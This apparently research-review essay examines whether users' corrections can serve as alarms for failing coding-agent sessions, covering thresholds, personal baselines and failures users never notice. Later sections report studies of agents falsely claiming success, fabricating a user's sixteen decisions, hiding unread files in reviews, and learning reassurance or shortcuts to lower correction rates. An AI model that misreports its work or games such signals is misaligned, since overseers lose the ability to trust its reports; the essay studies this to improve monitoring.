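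A rule that flags five corrections in a row raises a false alarm about every 97 turns if users correct 45% of healthy turns. At 74%, the pushback rate for visual design in *SWE-chat*, it would raise one about every 13 turns. If users corrected 20% of healthy turns and 60% of failing ones, false alarms would be 3,900 turns apart, but the rule would take about 30 turns to detect a failure instead of 13. Correction rates also differ between code editors and command-line tools, so a threshold that works in one may not work in the other.

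Classifiers can lose accuracy on a new product. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) tested a keyword rule that detects when users repeat a request. On SharpInsight, the authors' Chinese-language agent for business analysis, the rule had 94% precision and 46% sensitivity. On 60 Chinese conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, precision fell to 75% and sensitivity to 21%. Another rule searched for the Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its hits came from the word for "AI", which begins with the same two characters.

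LLM judges, which are language models that label transcripts, can also disagree. When Ren and Ahn had two models look for cases where the agent overstated its work, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 53 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 15. A company that switched from the first model to the second would see a sharp drop in flagged cases even if its agent hadn't changed.

The share of failing sessions also varies. Only 5.6% of SharpInsight sessions contained a turn in which the agent failed to deliver an answer. If those were the failing sessions, an alarm with 60% sensitivity and a 20% false alarm rate would have a precision of 15%, half the precision in the *SWE-chat* example.

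### Changes from one year to the next

A threshold can become outdated even within a single product. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of misalignment episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026 by an average of 0.000264 episodes per turn each day, or about 0.12 episodes per turn over the whole period. Command-line sessions have a lower rate and became more common towards the end, which explains some of the decline. But by a rough calculation, even a complete move from editors to the command line would lower the rate by only about 0.08.

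The types of failure changed too. Broken constraints, such as ignoring an instruction to wait for approval, made up a growing share of episodes, as did agents' inaccurate reports about their own work. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work made up a shrinking share. When the researchers analysed editors and the command line separately, the share of broken constraints grew in both. The share of inaccurate reports also grew in both, but by too little to rule out chance. Since the total fell, the failures whose share grew may not have become more frequent.

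This shift could change how soon users object. A developer may quickly notice that an agent has ignored an explicit instruction, but a false report of success can hide a failure until someone tests the result. In one session, an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer got a database error when trying to use the feature. If more failures are of this kind, corrections will arrive later, and a threshold based on older sessions will take longer than expected to detect failures.

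The correction rate doesn't always fall when agents' work improves. Between the April and September 2026 versions of *SWE-chat*, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%, but the pushback rate also rose, from 41% to 46%. The newer version covers more than three times as many repositories and a different mix of agents, so the two versions can't show how the same users' behaviour changed. Still, an alarm set to the April rate would have received more corrections in the September data, even though developers kept a larger share of the agents' code.

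### How to validate a threshold

No published threshold for flagging single sessions seems to have been tested on new users of a modern AI agent. The closest work is Ren and Ahn's test for whether a new version of a whole service is worse than the old one. They randomly split SharpInsight's 1,136 users in half 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the test flagged was a false alarm.

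A standard test of seven measures, which treated all turns as independent, raised at least one false alarm in 98% of these splits. A few heavy users were enough to shift some of the measures. Ren and Ahn then used a test that accounts for multiple turns from the same user. They set its thresholds on half of the splits, and it raised false alarms in only 4.5% of the others. But those other splits contained the same people, so the result doesn't show that the thresholds would work for new users.

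The stricter test was also much less sensitive. When the researchers planted artificial defects in the logs, the share of repeated requests had to rise by 18 percentage points, from 13.6%, for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

To validate an alarm for single sessions, researchers first need to label which sessions failed, and to do so without looking at the corrections. The *SWE-chat* ratings don't meet this condition because the rating instructions count repeated corrections against the agent. *SWE-Together* is a better model because it scores the final code against a fixed list of requirements and counts the user's corrections separately, so a session with many corrections can still count as a success. Users often add requirements along the way, so the people or models that judge a session should see those requests but not the complaints. To measure detection delay, the judges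 would also have to mark the turn in which the trouble began.

Users' later behavior can provide a second check. When a SharpInsight session failed, the user's next session repeated the request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a success. Return rates alone would be misleading, because 79% of users returned within seven days of a failure and only 60% within seven days of a success. Presumably, many returned after a failure because they had to try again. If a user doesn't return, Ren and Ahn treat the outcome as unknown instead of assuming that the user was satisfied.

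Researchers should then set the threshold on one group of users and test it on another. In *SWE-chat*, 78% of the 589 users contributed more than one session, so a random split of sessions would put many of the same people in both groups, and the alarm could score well by learning their habits. Splitting by user is necessary even if the alarm later adjusts to each user. The test sessions should also come from later months than the ones used to set the threshold, because a live alarm always runs on sessions newer than its data. Ren and Ahn deliberately avoided splitting their data by time, so their false alarm rate doesn't account for drift.

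Results should be reported separately for short and long sessions. At SharpInsight, 3.4% of one-turn sessions had a failure, compared with 16.7% of sessions with five or more turns. An alarm that just flagged long sessions would therefore look useful in the results for all sessions combined. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 failing sessions in each length group. If one session in eight fails, each group needs about 740 sessions, and more if many come from the same users.

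After each model release, and whenever the classifier changes, the developer should label new sessions and re-estimate the correction rates. The probability threshold can stay the same if false alarms and missed failures are as harmful as before, but it may correspond to a different number of corrections. The developer should also test whether the response to an alarm helps by withholding it at random in some flagged sessions. If those sessions end just as well as the other flagged sessions, the response isn't helping, even if the alarm is accurate.

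## How much of the correction rate comes from the user?

An alarm with a baseline of corrections on 45% of healthy turns is using an average over many people. Some rarely object to anything, while others correct small details in almost every turn. A user's temperament, expertise, experience with the tool, supervision style and choice of tasks all seem to affect how often they correct an agent. No published study seems to have measured how much each factor contributes for coding agents. A product can still allow for many of these differences by comparing each user with their own past behaviour.

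### Temperament

People differ widely in how often they complain. In one of two surveys in *Everyday Complaining Versus Retail Complaining* (Kowalski, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026), 215 adults estimated that they complained about everyday matters 7.8 times a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5. For products and services they paid for, the average was 1.9 and the standard deviation 3.0. Since nobody can complain fewer than zero times, such a wide spread suggests that most people complain rarely and a few complain very often. In the second survey, of 238 people, those who scored high on neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) were more prone to complain, while agreeable and optimistic people were less prone to.

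The paper separates being dissatisfied from deciding to complain. A dissatisfied person may stay silent, and a fairly satisfied one may complain because complaining is likely to achieve something. Typing a correction takes little effort and often gets results, so even a contented user might send many.

Medical research also links complaints to personality. *Trait Neuroticism and the Nocebo Effect* reports a correlation of 0.46 between neuroticism and the physical symptoms people reported before any treatment, so neuroticism accounts for about 21% of the differences in reported symptoms. But people high in neuroticism may actually have more symptoms, not just report more. Jokela (2024), in *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems*, tested whether personality changes how severe the same problem seems. About 12,600 mostly older Americans rated the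 health of fictional people, and no personality trait correlated above 0.10 with their ratings. Personality may therefore influence which problems people have, or whether they mention them, more than how bad they think a given problem is. If the same holds for software, two users might agree that a web page is broken but differ in whether they tell the agent.

None of these studies involved AI agents. The closest evidence comes from Nam and colleagues, who rated the tone of messages from 372 Google developers. The developers averaged about 97 turns each over nine weeks, about 7 of them negative. Even if all the developers had been equally irritable, chance alone would have given most of them between 2 and 12 negative turns. A developer with 11 negative turns may therefore be no more irritable than one with 3.

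Nam and colleagues also compared each developer's average tone over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Developers who came back mostly had averages near neutral, while the averages of those who left varied more and were more negative. The correlation was only 0.15, so tone explained about 2% of the variation in who returned. Some of the wider spread may be due to chance if the developers who left had written fewer messages. Nam and colleagues also warn that personality and stress affect tone.

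Politeness probably distorts a correction rate less than it distorts a measure of tone, because a polite request like "Sorry, could you use numbered pages instead?" is still a correction.

### Expertise

Experts may correct an agent more often because the agent does more work in each of their turns. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used Claude to rate each user's expertise at the task in hand. Each message led to about 5 agent actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in a typical expert session. If every action had a 1% chance of needing a correction, novices would correct about 5% of turns and experts about 11%, even though the agent was equally reliable and both groups were equally strict.

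The study can't show whether experts correct the agent more often. One of the three signs of expertise that Claude looked for was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around, so users who correct often tend to get higher expertise ratings.

Expertise also affects whether a session recovers from trouble, which Anthropic defines as clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. After adjusting for the type and estimated value of the work, 60% of novices' troubled sessions still ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for intermediate and expert users. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%. Three corrections from a novice may therefore be a more urgent warning than three from an expert.

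### Experience and style of supervision

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that users with about 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Yet full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750.

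Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so some of the change in auto-approval may only mean that people have found the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and users interrupt more often when a task is complex.

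It's also unclear how much individual users changed. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have interrupted more than others from the start. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

Some of the reasons for interrupting also depend on the user. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and they may have forgotten to mention that context earlier. Slow or excessive work by the agent accounted for 17%, and about 19% had little to do with failure.

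Some interruptions are a normal part of careful supervision. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interruptions came right after the agent took the step that ends planning and starts the work, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all actions. These users had apparently read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent touched any code.

The same correction rate can mean opposite things. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be closely watching an agent that works well, or may normally interrupt 5% and be interrupting more because the agent is working badly. A low rate can mean that the agent is doing well, that the user approves every step in advance, or that nobody is checking the agent's work.

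A falling rate is ambiguous too. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests a better agent only because success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Otherwise, the fall could have meant that staff had stopped reading the output. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, because the intervention count covers all sessions while the success rate, as judged by Claude, covers only the most difficult ones.

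### Preferences and changes of mind

Baumann and colleagues had a language model assign each *SWE-chat* session one of three personas, or "other" if none fitted. The personas are the expert nitpicker described earlier; the vague requester, who gives broad instructions, leaves most decisions to the agent and rarely corrects details; and the mind changer, who switches goals partway through. Five corrections from a nitpicker may mean very little, but even one from a vague requester is unusual.

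Mind changers, the users who change their goal, account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Users push back after 46% of prompts, so changes of goal can explain only a small part of the pushback. However, the pushback label also covers smaller changes of plan in other sessions.

A persona is only partly a lasting trait. Users' most common persona matched 74.5% of their sessions on average. This overstates how consistent people are, because a user with one session always matches and a user with two can't score below 50%. If the average includes the 22% of users with only one session, the figure for the rest is about 67%. But the model agreed with human labels in only 69% of test sessions, and labelling errors can make consistent users look inconsistent. A product that permanently labelled someone a nitpicker would often be wrong about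 the next session.

Users also have different standards for acceptable work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied the journals of 145 first-year software engineering students, who recorded 962 turns with AI tools and reported 172 interventions. In 74% of the interventions, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or complicated, while only 17% involved an error. Most interventions therefore depended on the student's view of what the project needed. The course taught design more than programming, so errors may account for a larger share of interventions in ordinary coding.

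Students also seem to have differed in how readily they found fault. They rated 82% of outputs "perfect" and 17% as having "minor flaws", but only 25 students ever used both ratings. If all students had been equally critical and recorded the same number of turns, about 100 would have used both. But some students may have had easier tasks, since turns in the same journal came from the same piece of work. A "minor flaws" rating also required a written explanation, which gave students a reason to choose "perfect".

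### Separating users, tasks and failures

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate all these influences together. Call the chance that a turn draws a correction *P*. The model adds up contributions to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*):

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = average + user + task + session + *b* × experience + *d* × failing

The user term is positive for people who correct more than average and negative for those who correct less. The task term does the same for types of work, such as visual design. The session term covers anything else that lasts the whole session, such as a vague first request or the user's mood. "Experience" could be the number of earlier sessions. "Failing" is 1 while the session is in a failure regime and 0 otherwise, so *d* measures how much a failure raises the log-odds of a correction.

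The user, task and session terms are random effects. The model assumes that each set follows a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) also uses random effects, for repositories and individual commits, to analyse edits to computer-checked proofs.

The widths of the curves answer the question of how much comes from the user. Suppose that the standard deviations are 0.8 for users, 0.5 for tasks and 0.6 for sessions. With an average rate of 45%, a user one standard deviation below the mean corrects 27% of turns, and one above it corrects 65%. The user's share of the variation is:

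0.8² / (0.8² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 3.29) = 14%

The constant 3.29 represents the random variation from one turn to the next in a logistic model. If we leave it out, users account for 51% of the variation. This larger share is the relevant one for an alarm that watches many turns, because random variation partly cancels out across turns while the user's habits remain.

To fit the model, researchers need the same independent failure labels they need to validate a threshold, and users who do several types of task. In *SWE-chat*, users push back after 74% of prompts about debugging version-control data, but 61% of those prompts come from the repository of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. The high rate could be due to the task or to that company's developers.

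Demanding users may also choose harder tasks, and a simple user term can't fully separate the two effects. Shakiba and Chaffey handle a similar problem in their study of how confident students felt in judging outputs. They split a predictor into each student's average and how far a given turn departs from it. On a five-point scale, the same student's confidence was 0.43 points lower for outputs with minor flaws than for perfect ones. Students who found flaws more often were also less confident overall. Lasting differences between students made up about 52% of the variation that the ratings didn't explain. A model of corrections could similarly include the usual difficulty of a user's tasks and how much harder or easier the current one is.

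A classifier's mistakes can also look like differences between users. If it often misses corrections from people who write politely, those people will appear to correct less than others. This does little harm to an alarm that uses the same classifier, but it would mislead a researcher studying temperament.

Another approach is to keep the user the same and change the agent. *SWE-WhatIf* builds a simulated user from a recorded session, including what the real user wanted and why they accepted or rejected the work. In one test, the simulated users worked with two versions of an agent, one that repeated actions the real users had objected to and one that avoided them. The researchers scored each session by how many of the user's goals the agent met and how few messages it needed. The version that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, so the agent's behaviour affects how well a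 session goes even when the user stays the same.

In 52% of replays, the simulated users asked at least once for extra work that the real user hadn't requested. The project also found that which of five models performed best depended on how users gave their instructions, for instance whether they provided details at the start. A single term for each user can't capture this, because the same person may be more demanding with one agent than with another.

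### A personal baseline

A live product doesn't need the full model to adjust for its users. It can estimate a personal baseline, which is one user's usual correction rate when the agent is working normally. The simplest estimate divides the user's past corrections by past turns, but a newcomer who corrected both of the first two turns would then have a baseline of 100%. A better method starts from the average for all users and gives the person's own record more weight as it grows:

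baseline = (*n* × average + corrections) / (*n* + turns)

Here *n* is the number of turns the average counts as. If *n* is 10 and the average is 45%, a new user starts as if they had already corrected 4.5 of 10 turns. If they then make 12 corrections in 100 turns, their baseline becomes (4.5 + 12) / (10 + 100), or 15%. This is slightly higher than the observed 12% because the formula pulls, or "shrinks", the baseline towards the average.

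The right value of *n* depends on how much users' baselines differ. A value of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If users were more alike, the average would be a better guide and *n* should be larger.

The meaning of a run of corrections depends on the user's baseline correction rate. If a user's baseline is 15%, the chance of three or more corrections in five healthy turns is about 2.7%, so a run like that is a warning. If the baseline is 60%, the chance is 68%, and the same run is routine.

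The table assumes that a failure multiplies every user's odds of making a correction by the same factor, which raises an average user's probability of making one from 45% to 75%. The last column starts from a 10% probability of failure.

| Personal baseline | Three or more corrections in five healthy turns | Correction rate when failing | Probability of failure after three corrections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
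| 15% | 2.7% | 39% | 67% |
| 45% | 41% | 75% | 34% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 24% |

An alarm can use these personal rates in place of the general *p* and *q* in the CUSUM score or the filter. It will then give more weight to corrections from people who rarely make them, and treat an uncorrected turn from someone who corrects often as stronger evidence that the session is going well.

Even with a personal baseline, a quiet user will leave some problems unreported. If the user corrects the agent on 39% of turns when a session is failing, a given five-turn window contains three or more corrections only 31% of the time. The rule therefore raises few false alarms for this user but misses most failing windows.

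The baseline is also uncertain. After 12 corrections in 100 turns, the user's true rate is probably between 9% and 22%. At 22%, the chance of three or more corrections in five healthy turns is about 7% rather than 2.7%.

### Where the baseline fails

A new user's baseline is mostly the average. After five turns, a typical length for a command-line session, the average still has two thirds of the weight. Someone who corrected three of those turns would have a baseline of 50%. At the pace of the Google developers, it would take about nine weeks to collect 100 turns. Starting from the average for new users would help, since they interrupt less often than experienced ones. But the alarm would still have the least data on novices, who are also the most likely to give up.

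For people whose tasks are always hard, a baseline drawn from all their sessions would count much of the trouble as normal. Suppose someone corrects 20% of turns in normal work and 48% in failing sessions, and half of their turns are in failing sessions. Their recorded rate is then 34%. A 34% baseline implies that 22% of healthy five-turn windows would contain three or more corrections, when the true figure is 6%. The baseline should therefore include only sessions that went well, as judged by something other than the corrections, but this would leave hardly any data for a person whose sessions almost never go well.

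The same difficulty applies across sessions, because troubled sessions tend to follow one another, as Tang and colleagues found. If a faulty project file causes problems for weeks, a user's personal baseline will slowly rise to match the higher correction rate.

Users' habits also change. If someone's interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% with experience, an old baseline will make ordinary supervision look like a sign of failure. The product could give recent turns more weight, for example by multiplying the old baseline by 0.98 after each turn and adding 0.02 if the user made a correction. But the baseline would then also rise during a long decline in the agent's work, making the decline look normal. If a failure raises a user's rate from 15% to 39%, this baseline will reach about 30% after 50 turns. A slower update would delay that rise but also take longer to adjust to real changes in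 habit.

Users also adapt to the agent. Someone who learns that it ignores requests about style may stop making them, which lowers the correction rate even though the agent hasn't improved. Another user may start writing more detailed instructions after several failures, and the agent then makes fewer mistakes. The number of corrections alone can't distinguish these cases.

Finally, a personal baseline requires a record of each person's behavior. The simplest record is a count of the user's turns and corrections, which the product could store on the user's own computer. More detailed records could reveal much more. In its study of expertise, Anthropic inferred users' occupations in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names, vocabulary, and references to legal filings or clinical data. It did this for research, using a privacy-preserving tool, but a company could use similar methods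 to profile individuals. Even a correction rate could serve as a crude personality test, since complaining is related to neuroticism and agreeableness. An employer who saw this rate might decide that a careful reviewer is difficult to work with.

Not every company can build such a record. Anthropic can link a user's sessions in Claude Code, but it can't reliably group requests from other companies' products into sessions. Those companies would have to keep the records themselves, and a user who switched products would have no record in the new one.

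## Which failures draw no correction?

Comparing users with their own past behaviour helps only if they object to at least some of the agent's failures. Many failures are invisible, meaning that the user gives no overt sign of them. In one large set of chatbot conversations, these outnumbered visible failures by more than six to one. Programmers seem more likely to spot mistakes and complain, but coding agents often report success they haven't achieved, which gives the user less reason to check.

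### A study of 100,000 chatbot conversations

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 everyday English ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. They took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Potts and Sudhof first had two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge whole transcripts, but the models disagreed too often. They then had three models tag each turn with any of 63 signals, such as the assistant contradicting itself or the user repeating a request. An annotating model read only a summary of these tags and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. In a test on 10,000 conversations, this raised agreement between the two annotators from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84.

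A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the assistant, showed frustration, repeated the request or asked a pointed question about the answer. If the user reacted to some problems and missed others, the conversation counted as mixed. Of the 62,557 conversations that failed, 12% were visible failures, 79% invisible and 9% mixed. An alarm based on these user reactions could therefore detect at most 21% of the failed conversations.

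In the most common type of invisible failure, the user walks away without saying that the problem isn't solved. In a silent mismatch, the assistant answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. In the third type, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, often with invented details, and the user accepts it. Each of these types alone was more common than visible failure. A correction alarm is best suited to a rare type that Potts and Sudhof call a death spiral, in which the user keeps correcting the assistant and it keeps giving much the same answer.

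The high agreement between annotators doesn't show that the labels are right. Both annotators worked from the same summaries, so any mistake in a summary would mislead both. The models agreed less on the tags themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missing what the user wanted. The study also couldn't ask the users whether they were satisfied. On the other hand, the labelling models must have missed some failures too. (The overlap between independent monitors can give a rough estimate of how many failures all of them miss.)

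### Short conversations and newer models

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Almost any failure in these conversations is invisible by definition, because the user never writes again to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. This is the fairer figure for judging an alarm, which needs at least one follow-up message, but the alarm would still get no signal from half of the longer conversations that fail.

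To test whether the results were specific to old models, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, and each newer model failed in fewer than 10%. Most of the newer models' failures were again invisible.

The fall in failures is informative, but the failures were bound to stay invisible because no user saw the new answers to object to them. The test also used bare models instead of finished products, and user messages from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own, and may have overlooked errors it would make itself. In the main study, by contrast, the judge was far more capable than the models it judged.

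The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If the same share of all one-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed for the overall rate to be 63%. Perhaps nearly every long conversation with an older model contained some problem, the sample was unusual, or the labels are less stable than they appear from the agreement figures.

### Insecure and discarded code

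Of the ten most common subjects in the study, software development had the strongest association with visible failure. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check an answer more easily and are more inclined to object. The share of failures that are invisible may therefore be lower for coding agents, but *SWE-chat* contains two kinds of failure that the correction rate doesn't reflect.

Insecure code is one failure that draws no correction. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for code written by humans alone. The rate for jointly written code was 0.15. Yet users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in all three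 groups. All of these vulnerabilities were in code that users had committed, so no correction had removed them before the commit.

The comparison shows that an ordinary correction rate doesn't mean the code is secure, but it doesn't prove that users check fully agent-written code less carefully. At 0.47 per 1,000 lines, vulnerabilities are so rare that the pushback rate would hardly change even if users objected to every one. The projects and tasks also differ between the groups, and a third of all findings come from a single rule about automated build scripts. Baumann and colleagues also cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security, which would make them less likely to object.

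The other kind is code that users delete. The agents overwrote 8.1% of the code they produced, typically after the user had pushed back, while users deleted 29.8% before committing. In 92 of the 100 deletions that the researchers checked, the deleted code didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

Some of this code may have been temporary, and some users may have complained before deleting it. A Stanford database that uses the *SWE-chat* sessions from Baumann and colleagues counts an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back, so the answer can count as accepted even when the developer deletes the code without comment.

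Users deleted 26.7% of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 31.7% in sessions where both the user and the agent wrote code. Baumann and colleagues note that the lower rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

Anthropic uses a stricter standard in its research on coding sessions, counting a session as successful only if there is verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. This avoids treating a user's silence as success, but the vulnerabilities in *SWE-chat* were also in committed work.

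### Reports of success that didn't happen

An agent oversells its work when it leads the user to believe the work is more complete, or better tested, than the agent's own records support. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then discovered that its code threw away every database command, because each one began with a comment.

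*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research lab Transluce, used Claude Opus 5 to look for overselling in 4,788 *SWE-chat* sessions. The study found overselling in 34.7% of the sessions and severe cases in 1.8%. A case was severe if the agent blatantly misled the user or if the false report had serious consequences, such as hiding that an untested change had gone live. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%.

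Some of the mild cases hardly matter. In one, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page without logging in. A second model tried to refute every severe verdict but not the mild ones, so the 1.8% figure for severe cases is better checked than the 34.7% for mild ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar overall rate by hand. They compared one report from each of 435 *SWE-chat* sessions with the record of the agent's work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

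Users do not seem to object to most of the inaccurate reports that agents give of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) states that such reports make up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes that Tang and colleagues identified from developers' objections. That is about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Transluce found overselling in about twice that share of sessions. The comparison is rough, because Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition and partly different sessions.

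When an agent oversells its work, it removes the user's reason to object, because users often decide from the agent's report whether to look any further. In one severe case in Transluce's study, an agent was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions about a project, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned empty answers. The agent made up sixteen decisions, recorded them as the user's, and presented a summary. The user noticed only because they had expected to be asked.

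A false report can be even harder to notice when the task is to find problems. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, some of which contained planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A user would have to redo the review or read the agent's log to discover the gap. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

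Agents' mistaken reports also seem mostly to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A user can therefore generally believe an agent that admits failure, but has more reason to check one that reports success.

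Overselling can disable a correction alarm. The CUSUM example assumed that users correct 45% of healthy turns and 75% of failing ones. Suppose the agent oversells half of its failing turns, and users correct only 30% of those because they trust the report. The correction rate in failing sessions then drops to about 53%. The score now falls by an average of 0.11 per failing turn instead of rising by 0.19, so the alarm rarely sounds, however long the failure lasts. Even with the alarm adjusted to the new rate, the score would rise by an average of only about 0.011 per failing turn and take roughly 400 turns to reach the 4.6 threshold.

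When users do catch a false report, they often complain more than once. Yang and colleagues studied 286 such cases, in which the agent had admitted the mistake. Dealing with the mistake took 4.3 user turns on average, and 40% of the users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first challenged the report, the share was 31%. An alarm could detect these repeated complaints, but only after the user had discovered the problem.

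### Abandonment as a substitute

Dissatisfied users may often leave without a word, but satisfied users leave too, which makes leaving hard to use as a sign of failure in an alarm. When the two annotators in Potts and Sudhof's study read only the transcripts, they agreed on whether the user had walked away in just 49% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.16. Their agreement rose to 0.81 when they worked from the shared summaries of signals, but perhaps only because they were following the same cues.

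Abandonment also becomes a weaker sign as models improve. If a monitor had flagged every conversation that ended after one message, about 42% of its flags would have been correct with the older models, going by the 2,000 conversations in the rerun. With the newer models, fewer than 10% would be correct if people left after the first answer as often as before.

An agent in a live session can't distinguish a user who has given up from one who has taken a break, and by the time the difference is clear, it's too late to help. Abandonment is therefore more useful for monitoring a whole service than a live session, especially when combined with whether users repeat the request in their next session, as they often did after failures at SharpInsight. *SWE-chat* is of little use for testing this because it is missing many abandoned sessions, but a company with complete logs of its own agent could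 test it.

### Long runs with few user turns

Long turns delay an alarm even more than they delay a single correction, because the CUSUM alarm set at 11 points needs about 12 failing turns to sound. Those turns take the agent four minutes at 20 seconds each, the median for Claude Code in *SWE-chat*, and 11 hours at 55 minutes each, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds.

Users of such agents often see little except the final report. Yang and colleagues describe developers who hand over a task and come back later to read what the agent did. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that agents probably oversell their work more often when used the way he uses them, which includes hard-to-check tasks and long unsupervised runs. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that overselling is more common where users have fewer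 chances to object.

An error that the user doesn't question may mislead another agent that later continues the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a project's list of open tasks had grown from 6 to 14, although the agent had added only four. The user asked how that was possible, and the agent corrected the number in a status file that a later agent could have relied on.

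Agents can also delegate work to helper agents within a single turn. Smyth and colleagues tested six models with and without helpers. Reviews with helpers covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap.

### When a low correction rate becomes the goal

A company might train its agent by rewarding it when users object less. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of turns and users object to 60% of these failures, so the correction rate is 18% (ignoring objections to good work). If training halves the number of failures, the rate drops to 9%. The agent earns the same reward if it fails as often as before but sounds so reassuring that users object to only 30% of the failures, because the rate is again 9%. On hard tasks, learning to reassure may be easier than learning to do the work.

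In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. Like a correction, a thumbs-down records what the user thinks just after reading an answer, before any hidden problem has come to light.

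Later evidence from agents mostly concerns automated graders instead of users. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, a 2025 model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding the model for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training caused this. They suggest that graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing report. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that the models always did the work they reported, and so never learned the difference between doing work and reporting it.

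In another case that Yang and colleagues cite, a model that simulates environments for agents learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate. But in an earlier test they also cite, fixed persuasive answers that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. An agent probably has to do some real work for its assurances to be convincing, and most oversold coding work contains genuine changes.

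An agent trained on corrections might also learn to behave differently with different users. *Why models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's abilities influenced whether it satisfied the wording of a task without doing what the user wanted. If an agent could recognise users who rarely check its work, it might take more shortcuts with them, and these users would also be the least likely to correct it.

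An agent could learn to hide its failures even if no one directly rewards low correction rates. For example, Baumann and colleagues suggest training models on their session success ratings, which penalise repeated corrections. A developer who trains on such ratings should also compare the agent's reports with the record of what it did, as Smyth and colleagues recommend. If corrections fall while false reports become more common, the agent has probably learned to hide its failures.

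## How do corrections compare with automated monitors?

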